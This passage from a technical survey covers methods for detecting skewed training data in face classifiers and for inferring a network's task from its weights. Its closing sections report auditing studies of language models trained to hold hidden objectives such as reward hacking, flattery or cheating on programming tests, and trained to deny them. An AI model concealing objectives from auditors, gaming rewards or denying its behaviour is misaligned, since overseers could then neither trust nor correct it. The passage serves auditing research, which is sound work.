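Teotia and colleagues did include a balanced model in a separate experiment on sex classifiers. They made six training sets in which $P$% of the men and $(100-P)$% of the women wore glasses, with $P$ running from 50 to 100. Glasses give no information about sex when $P$ is 50, but when it is 100, every man and no woman wears them, so a network could classify everyone by detecting glasses. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and dissected its second-to-last convolutional layer.

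If a set has equal numbers of men and women, half of its photographs show glasses whatever the value of $P$. Changing $P$ changes only the link between glasses and sex, so an increase in glasses units can't be due to more photographs showing glasses.

The model trained at 100% had more than three times as many glasses units as the balanced one. The four models in between had about as many as the balanced one, so a severe flaw in the data could leave the number of glasses units almost unchanged.

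One reason may be that the link with sex becomes useful mainly at the extreme. With equal numbers of men and women, the information that glasses give about sex, in bits, is

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p = P/100$. One bit is enough to determine a person's sex completely. The table assumes that the six levels were ten points apart:

| Men with glasses | Women with glasses | Correct guesses from glasses alone | Information about sex |
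|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

The last step adds almost half of the information. The sex model in the main comparison was about 91% accurate on ordinary photographs, so over most of the range glasses predict sex less accurately than the rest of the face does. A network may therefore gain little from devoting many more units to glasses until they predict sex perfectly.

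The other possible reason is that the count is insensitive, since many units could respond somewhat more to glasses without passing the threshold for a label. Some evidence supports this. The number of units assigned to the eye region rose as $P$ increased, while the number assigned to the cheeks fell, so the networks were apparently changing at intermediate levels too. But an auditor who didn't already suspect glasses would learn little from extra eye-region units, since these could equally reflect eyebrows or eye make-up.

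The results also make the explanation of the smile model less convincing. Teotia and colleagues use a 60% skew to explain why most of the model's units matched one sex, but 60% is close to the bottom of this range, where the glasses count barely moved. The comparison isn't exact, because signs of a person's sex are spread over the whole face and may be easier to pick up than glasses.

### Tying greyscale to sex

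In a second experiment, Teotia and colleagues converted $P$% of the men's photographs and $(100-P)$% of the women's to greyscale. They used the first stage of their method to score how strongly each unit favoured greyscale or colour, and counted a unit as biased if its greyscale or colour share was above 0.55. Because a network can detect colour in its early layers, they examined one layer in each of ResNet-50's four blocks.

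All four layers had more biased units at 100% than at 50%. The number rose evenly in the third layer but fluctuated in the others before climbing steeply at the end. At 100%, almost all units in every layer had a strong preference.

The last of the four layers had by far the largest percentage of biased units at every level, including 50%, where greyscale had no link with sex. A high percentage of biased units is therefore not enough to show that the training data were skewed. The increase in biased units between the 50% and 100% levels is much better evidence, but finding it required a balanced model for comparison. Some of the fluctuations could also be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs for these experiments either.

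### Comparing how strongly a network responds to each group

In the smile, glasses and greyscale cases, something irrelevant to the task may correlate with the label. Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases*, call this confounding bias when a third variable influences the labels. They distinguish it from sampling bias, where some groups are rare in the data and the network doesn't learn their distinctive features.

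Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *InsideBias*, looked for sampling bias in sex classifiers. Their photographs came from DiveFace, which has 72,000 images of 24,000 people, divided equally between three broad groups by origin: East Asian (group A), African or South Asian (group B) and European (group C). For each of two architectures, a VGG and a ResNet, they trained three skewed models and one balanced model, each on 18,000 images split equally between men and women. For each skewed model, 90% of the images came from one group and 5% from each of the others.

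Their idea was that a network should respond more strongly to the kinds of face it saw often. For one photograph, they average the response of each channel over all its positions and take the highest of these averages as the layer's activation:

$$\lambda = \max_i \; \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)$$

Here $A_i(x,y)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$, and the layer's response map has $n_1$ by $n_2$ positions. They average $\lambda$ over the photographs of each group, then divide the lowest group average by the highest to get the activation ratio. The ratio is 1 if the layer responds equally strongly to all the groups. They classify the model as biased if the ratio is below some threshold.

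For example, the VGG trained mostly on group B had activations of 2.24 for group A, 3.25 for group B and 2.61 for group C in its last convolutional layer. The ratio is 2.24/3.25, or 0.69. These were all the ratios:

| Training photographs | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% group A | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 90% group B | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 90% group C | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Serna and colleagues calculated these ratios from 15 photographs, five from each group. The networks classified all 15 correctly with almost complete confidence, so the skew was not visible in their outputs.

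A few photographs can be enough because each one gives a graded number, whereas accuracy only counts whether each answer was right. On the full test set, the VGG trained mostly on group C was right for 96.7% of group C and 92.5% of group A. An 80% chance of detecting that gap from right and wrong answers alone requires about 440 photographs per group, by a standard calculation.

But there are only eight models, one for each combination of architecture and training data. A threshold of 0.92 would sort all eight correctly, but such a threshold is easy to find after seeing the ratios. The paper also doesn't show how much the ratio would change with another 15 photographs or another seed.

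The ratio also doesn't measure how badly a group fares. The VGG model trained mostly on group A and the one trained mostly on group C had almost the same ratio, but the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.6 percentage points for the first and 4.3 for the second. A low ratio alone doesn't identify the over-represented group, and the activations may not either. In the VGG trained mostly on group A, they were almost equal for group A (2.90) and group B (2.89).

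### Reading the skew from the weights alone

Both dissection and InsideBias need test photographs, and the choice of photographs can mislead. Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021), in *IFBiD*, give the example of a sex classifier that is less confident about one man than another. A second comparison shows that glasses caused the difference, although the first comparison suggested ethnicity. Their alternative, inference-free bias detection (IFBiD), uses no photographs at inspection time. A second network, the detector, receives only the weights of a sex classifier and predicts how the classifier's training data were skewed.

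To train and test the detector, the researchers trained 36,000 sex classifiers with the same architecture, each starting from different random weights. Each classifier learned from 12,000 DiveFace photographs of people from one of three groups, which the paper calls Asian, Black and Caucasian. The detector was trained on 30,000 of the classifiers and tested on the other 6,000. The test classifiers had learned from different photographs than the training classifiers, so the detector couldn't succeed by recognising traces of particular images.

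The main difficulty is again that units have no fixed order, so two classifiers may have a similar filter (the weights that one channel applies to its input) in different positions. The best detector therefore applies the same small set of operations to every filter in a layer and keeps only the strongest result for each feature it computes, so the order of the filters doesn't matter. It does this for every layer and combines the results to choose one of the three groups.

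It chose correctly for 83% of the test classifiers, where chance is 33%. Serna and colleagues compared it with InsideBias, using 60 photographs, and with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which received all the weights as one long list:

| Method | Trained on Asian faces | Trained on Black faces | Trained on Caucasian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 71% | 30% | 26% |
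| InsideBias | 23% | 86% | 3% |
| IFBiD | 95% | 79% | 79% |

The support vector machine's results average 42%, so the skew is hard to find without a suitable way of comparing filters.

The InsideBias results on these thousands of models are surprisingly poor, given how cleanly its ratios separated the original eight. The paper doesn't explain how an activation ratio was turned into a detection here. If the method picked the group with the strongest activation, 97% of the classifiers trained only on Caucasian faces responded more strongly to another group, which would contradict the idea behind InsideBias. If it used a fixed threshold, the threshold may not have suited these networks, which were much smaller than the original ones.

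#### What the detector can't do

Serna and colleagues state that IFBiD can only inspect networks with exactly the same architecture as those used to train the detector. For each new design, an auditor would first have to train many networks with known skews. That was feasible here because each classifier had only about 100,000 weights. Far fewer training networks may be enough when the distinction is easy. In a parallel experiment on networks that classify coloured digits, a detector trained on 100 networks was about 90% accurate at telling a strong link between digit and colour from a weak one.

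The detector also can't determine whether a face model's training data was skewed. Each of the 36,000 classifiers was trained on a single group, so the detector would assign even a balanced classifier to one of the three groups. A 60% majority, like the one in the smile class, would be much harder to detect than any case it was tested on. The digit experiment suggests that degrees of skew are also harder to identify. The detector distinguished the strongest link from the weakest with over 99% accuracy, but its accuracy was about 70% when it had to choose among four strengths.

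We also don't know what the detector finds in the weights. It could be picking up skin colour from the first layer, where the filters act directly on the photograph's colours, or differences in lighting or image quality between the groups' photographs. The paper warns that hidden confounders may have affected the classifiers' training. Testing the detector on one layer's weights at a time would narrow this down, as would repeating the experiment with greyscale photographs.

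### Work from 2025 and 2026

Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026), in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, extended both methods and added a third, in experiments with more than 127,000 sex and digit classifiers. The successor to InsideBias replaces the activation ratio with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. The new method, SpaceBias, describes the neighbourhood of faces in the layer before the output and compares the resulting distributions for two groups. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

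$$D = \max_t \left| F_1(t) - F_2(t) \right|$$

where $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ are the shares of each group's values that are no higher than $t$. Two identical distributions give 0, and two that don't overlap give 1.

As the skewed training data approached balance, the differences between groups inside the networks shrank smoothly, and so did the methods' success at detecting them. This supports the idea that the count of glasses units stayed flat partly because of the threshold, since a graded measure can register changes that a count misses. The comparison is loose, because the severity of the skew seems to have been varied in the coloured digits rather than the faces. The smooth decline also means that mild skews, which are probably more common in practice, are the hardest to detect.

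Other recent methods, not specific to faces, try to name a flaw that nobody has specified in advance. *Say My Name* describes potential biases in words, based on the concepts a model has learned. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) extends the Network Dissection approach to every layer of a network to trace how concepts linked to a bias spread through it.

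*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a classifier's mistakes to look for flaws. It breaks a layer's responses down into concepts and calculates how they would have to change to move the output towards the correct answer. If the corrections for photographs wrongly assigned to a class repeatedly weaken the same concept, that concept is a candidate for the flaw. For example, if a sex classifier calls women with glasses men, the correction might weaken a glasses concept. On CelebA, suppressing the concepts found this way improved accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst, without retraining, which is evidence that the classifier used those concepts.

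The method still needs labelled photographs that the classifier gets wrong. If every man in those photographs wears glasses and no woman does, as in the most extreme training set above, a classifier that relies on glasses will make no mistakes for the method to trace.

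## Can a model's purpose be inferred from its internals?

People who check a face model for skewed training data usually know what the model is for, but someone who has only its weights and no documentation would have to infer its purpose. "Purpose" could mean the task the developer trained the model on, the computation it ended up performing, or the use its owner has in mind. These can all differ, and the owner's intention leaves no separate trace in the weights.

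### Task, computation and use

The task can affect all of a network's weights, but only through the labels and the loss function. In Teotia and colleagues' most extreme training set, every man wore glasses and no woman did. Two developers, one labelling those photographs by sex and the other by glasses, would produce the same labels. With the same architecture, seed and settings, they would also get identical networks, and nobody could tell from the weights which task either had in mind.

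Whatever its purpose, such a network's output on ordinary photographs might depend on glasses, on the rest of the face, or on both. An auditor can test this by showing the network photographs of women with glasses and men without them.

A model's intended use can't always be inferred from its internals. Suppose a company freezes a recognition network and trains a linear readout to estimate age from its embeddings. If each embedding has 512 numbers, the readout has 512 weights and a constant. The recognition network hasn't changed, so every test of it gives the same result as before. Only the readout's 513 numbers reflect the age task, and nobody could tell from them whether the company wants to stop children buying alcohol or to choose which adverts people see.

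If the company instead fine-tunes the whole network for age, the weights change, and a comparison with the original could detect this. But traces of the earlier task may survive, so an auditor could mistake an old task for the current one. Song and colleagues' two sex classifiers responded very differently to noise, probably because one had started as an identity network and the other as an object network.

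An intention can also affect the weights indirectly, through the choice of training data. A company that plans to check ages in shops might collect mostly photographs of teenagers. An auditor who detected this from the weights would learn about the photographs but not the company's purpose, because another company could have collected similar photographs for a different reason.

### From a feature back to a task

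Most of the experiments described so far start with a known task and look for the features it produces. An auditor has to reason in the other direction, and "sex classifiers have many sex-related units" doesn't imply that a network with many sex-related units is a sex classifier. Other networks may have them too. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of task $A$ given finding $F$ is

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_T P(F \mid T)\,P(T)}$$

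where the sum runs over all the candidate tasks $T$. The experiments estimate $P(F \mid A)$. To get $P(A \mid F)$, the auditor also needs to know how common the finding is under every other task and how likely each task was to begin with.

The probabilities in this example are invented. An auditor receives a face network with its output layer missing and finds that more than half of the units in a late layer are labeled "sex". The three candidates are a sex classifier, an identity network, and a smile classifier trained on photographs in which most of the smiling people were women.

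| Candidate | Probability before | Chance of the finding | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex classifier | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Identity network | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Skewed smile classifier | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A sex classifier would almost certainly show this finding, but observing it raises the probability that the network is a sex classifier only from 20% to 27%, because networks trained for any of the three tasks commonly show it. The network is still most likely to be an identity network.

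The auditor would do better with a profile of several readouts. For example, a readout for identity might perform poorly on new photographs from an unseen angle, while a readout for smiling does as well as a network trained to detect smiling.

| Finding | Sex classifier | Identity network | Skewed smile classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most units have sex labels | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Identity readout performs poorly | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
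| Smile readout matches a specialist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All three, if independent | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.504 |
| Probability after all three | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Both readouts are needed, because the identity readout nearly rules out an identity network and the smile readout separates the two classifiers. In Schwartz and colleagues' experiments, each face network gave the better readout for its own task, which is some reason to expect such profiles to differ in practice.

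The smile classifier's 90% probability depends on two assumptions. The first is that the findings are independent once the task is known. If a poorly trained network tends to fail several readouts at once, multiplying the probabilities counts the same evidence more than once. The second is that the list of candidates is complete. Suppose we add a network trained on many facial attributes at once, give it a starting probability of 10% and scale the others down to make room. If its chances of producing the three findings are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the smile classifier's probability falls to 68%, and the new candidate gets 24%.

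Getting real values for these tables would require training many networks for each task and counting how often each finding appears. The six-model dissection has only one network for most tasks, which is too few to estimate a probability.

### Does the network use what it contains?

A readout shows that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. This makes the network's purpose harder to infer, because a network can contain a lot of information that its task doesn't need. For example, identity embeddings retain some information about pose, although pose has little effect on the distances between them.

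Network Dissection has the same gap because it tests only whether part of a network responds to instances of a concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this coactivation and argues that it is necessary but not sufficient for representing the concept. The part must also play the concept's functional role, so that removing or changing that part removes or alters the concept's contribution to the prediction.

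Freiesleben also finds the coactivation evidence weak, because even the best example units had an IoU of at most 30%. To assess the units' functional role, he cites an earlier experiment in which removing units reduced accuracy on a class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. One network had up to 37 units labelled "airplane", and he expects removing all of them would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes.

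A removal experiment in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* answers part of this objection. Bau and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and forced chosen units in its last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of ski resorts, then removed whole groups and tested the network on other photographs:

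| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 units most important to a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced it by only 3.6 points on average.

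The important units also had sensible labels. The four that mattered most for ski resorts were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units that were important for many scenes tended to have higher IoUs, but a unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. One unit's IoU with "airplane" was only 9.0%, yet a simple threshold on its response distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

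This is good evidence that small groups of units can have large and specific effects. It doesn't settle Freiesleben's question about the 37 airplane units, because Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect on a scene rather than by their label. To test the labels directly, they would have to remove every unit labelled "snow" and check whether the network still used snow to recognise scenes.

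The test is also harder to interpret in a face model with only two outputs. The scene network could still recognise its 364 other classes, which showed that the damage was specific. A sex classifier has no other classes to check if removing 20 units lowers its accuracy. Researchers could instead compare the drop with the effect of removing 20 random units, or 20 units labelled for something else.

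The absence of units selective for a feature is also weak evidence about a model's purpose. Freiesleben describes experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which discouraging units from responding selectively to particular classes during training sometimes improved accuracy. So a network trained to estimate age might do it well even if dissection would label few of its units with an age group.

We learn more about what a network computes by showing that it uses a feature than by showing that the feature is present, but an auditor needs an output to test for use. If the output layer is missing, the auditor has to attach a new readout, and the result then depends partly on that readout. If the output layer is there, the auditor may not need the internals to guess the task, because running the network on labelled photographs would show whether its output varies with sex or smiling. Removing a feature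 would then be more useful for follow-up questions, such as whether a smile classifier relies on sex.

### Readouts and control tasks

A readout can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the attribute. A linear readout of a 512-number embedding can fit any division of 513 photographs into two classes, however arbitrary, unless the embeddings all lie on one hyperplane. Testing on new photographs usually guards against this, but it isn't enough for an identity network.

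Suppose an auditor has ten photographs of each of 400 people and trains a sex readout on eight per person. The readout classifies 98% of the remaining photographs correctly. A control task would replace the sex labels with a coin toss for each person and keep everything else the same. A good identity network places photographs of the same person close together, so a readout could learn which people got heads and also classify nearly all of the remaining photographs correctly. The 98% would then be no evidence that the network has a general representation of sex.

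If the auditor tests the readout on new people instead, the coin-toss labels can't be predicted better than chance on average, but sex can still be predicted if the network represents it in a general way. The difference in accuracy between the real and control labels is therefore more informative than the accuracy on the real labels alone. For something that changes between photographs, such as smiling, the coin should be tossed for each photograph rather than each person.

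A readout that would succeed on almost any labels would succeed whichever task the network had learned, so its success hardly changes the probabilities in the Bayes calculation.

### Predicting the training data from the weights

Researchers can train a network to predict how another network was trained, instead of choosing which features to look for. IFBiD used this approach to detect training on skewed face data. Most other work predicts which images or classes an object-recognition network learned from.

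Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 small networks on five datasets of digits, clothing or everyday objects, varying the architecture and training settings at random. They then trained classifiers to identify the dataset and these other choices from the networks' weights. The classifiers predicted the dataset fairly accurately, even from 5,000 consecutive weights, or about 5% of a typical network. The activation function, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the method of setting the starting weights were generally easier to identify.

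For a simple classifier, the best clue to a network's training dataset was how sharply neighbouring weights changed in the first layer's filters. Eilertsen and colleagues link this to the strength of the edges in the training images. Those edges would be the same for an age network and a sex network trained on the same photographs, so this clue probably wouldn't distinguish them. Eilertsen and colleagues studied only classifiers trained with the same loss, and they leave other tasks and losses to future work.

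Accuracy also depends on the number of candidate training sets. In *MLDS* (2021), a standard neural network matched networks to their training sets with 99% to 100% accuracy when there were five candidates. With 100 candidates, its accuracy was 46%, still far above the 1% expected by chance. Over the same increase, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 87% or 88% to 3%.

#### Why the starting point matters

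Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, trained two groups of 500 networks. Each network learned 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50, and a linear classifier predicted from its weights which classes it had learned. Chance accuracy was 50%. The classifier was 50.2% accurate for the group in which every network started from different random weights, and 84.4% accurate for the group in which they all started from one network that had been trained for a single pass over images of other classes.

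The likely reason is that networks with the same starting weights keep their units in roughly the same roles, so unit 12 in one can be compared with unit 12 in another. Adding networks with different starting weights to the classifier's training data lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 75.2%. The IFBiD detector did work on face networks with different random starting weights, but it ignored the order of the filters and had far more networks to learn from.

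Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, make direct use of the shared starting point. If a layer starts with weights $W_0$ and ends with weights $W$, they examine the displacement

$$\Delta = W - W_0$$

instead of $W$. The starting weights are the same for every network in a family, so they say nothing about which classes a particular network learned. The researchers also tried replacing $W_0$ with a reference that they adjusted during training to give the best predictions. The networks in this test had each learned 50 classes of everyday images, and the method had to say whether a given class was among them:

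| Starting network | Original weights | Displacement from the start | Displacement from a learned reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 92.4% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| MAE | 81.2% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| DINO | 77.9% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

Subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size made little difference, so the choice of reference matters. The method can also work without the original network, because the average weights of a family are a good enough starting value for the learned reference. A standard clustering method sorted a mix of 2,988 networks from the three transformer families perfectly by origin. The sorting needs to be accurate, because replacing 10% of a family's training examples with networks from other families lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

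The method generalised to new classes in a test on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a large model. In the larger of two collections of adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, accuracy was 98.5% on classes not used to fit the probe. But Shin and colleagues say their method recovers only coarse properties within a known family of models.

*W2T* (2026) comes closer to faces. It decodes adapters' attributes from their weights alone, and some of those adapters were trained on CelebA, a face dataset. It also tests whether an encoder trained on one task can find adapters for tasks it wasn't trained on. The encoder didn't always help. For adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, simply comparing the raw weights worked better.

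In the studies described here that report accuracies, a change of class or dataset also changed the images, so they don't show whether the task can be inferred from the weights when the images stay the same. John and colleagues' sex, age, pose and expression models have the right design for testing this, but there are only four of them. Researchers could train a few hundred such networks with different seeds and test whether a classifier can identify the task of a new one. It would probably do well, given how much a shared starting point helps. But it could only choose among the tasks it had been trained on, so it would label a network that estimates body weight as one of the four.

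### Searching language models for a trained-in objective

Researchers who study language models have tried a more open-ended version of this problem, in which the auditor has no list of possible answers. They train a model to have an unusual objective or habit, then ask people or other models to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams detected a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted.

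Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether a model's activations, the responses of its units, reveal what it was fine-tuned on. They had 33 models, fine-tuned on material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and, for each of the first five positions $j$ in the text, averaged the difference in a middle layer:

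$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the layer's response to text $i$ at position $j$, and $N$ is 10,000. They then turned this difference into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded the words the model was most likely to produce next, which included "stocks" and "investments" for the model trained on risky financial advice. Second, they added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

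The auditor was GPT-5. It saw these words and answers but not the fine-tuning data, and it could send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. For comparison, other auditors could only use prompts. Another language model graded each description of the objective from 1 to 5:

| What the auditor had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or above) | Detailed description (grade 4 or above) |
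|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

Access to activations clearly helped, but detailed descriptions were much less common than broad ones.

#### Was the training too narrow?

Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that a model trained only on texts about one subject can lower its loss by favouring that subject in every context. They found evidence for this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting unrelated text.

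Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, even when there was only one unrelated text for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of both, no auditor averaged a grade above 2. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace. Broad training to make a model answer questions as a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. The high success rates may therefore be weak evidence about models whose training was more varied.

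Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. To make the auditor's job harder, they also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one other tool in most conditions. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

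With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the models trained on documents describing their behaviour, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They hardly helped with models trained on example conversations, and they lowered the success rate when models had been trained more thoroughly not to admit their behaviour.

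Useful evidence in a model's activations may not be enough to identify its hidden behaviour. For models with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, features from a sparse autoencoder increased the auditor's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But for a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the auditor failed to guess the behaviour even though the features were related to competitive programming. These models were also narrowly trained, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may make them easier to audit than models whose problems develop more diffusely.

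### What carries over to face models

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting point should also work for face networks, since many of them start from a public identity or object network. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), fine-tuned language models could be grouped by subject using the average shift in their final-layer activations, but their raw weights grouped them poorly. An auditor could measure the same kind of shift in a face network by running it and its original version on the same photographs.

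The objection about narrow training is weaker here, because narrow training is normal for face models. Developers often train an age estimator on faces and ages alone. But the trace that Minder and colleagues found came from what all the training texts had in common, and a face model's training photographs all show faces, whatever the task. The average shift might therefore reveal only that someone fine-tuned the network on faces. To find the task, an auditor would probably have to examine how the shift varies between faces, for example whether it differs between old and young people.

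Face networks also don't produce words. An auditor can use a language model itself to turn the model's activations into words, but has to interpret the shift in a face network, which is a list of numbers, using labelled photographs or a second model such as CLIP. The auditor is therefore limited again to a list of candidate tasks, and can't name a task that nobody thought to label.

A face model is much easier to test than a language model with a hidden behaviour. The behaviour may appear only in particular conversations, and the number of possible conversations is enormous. A face model with its output layer attached produces an output for every photograph, so an auditor with a few thousand well-labelled photographs could probably tell an age estimator from a smile classifier without examining the internals of either.
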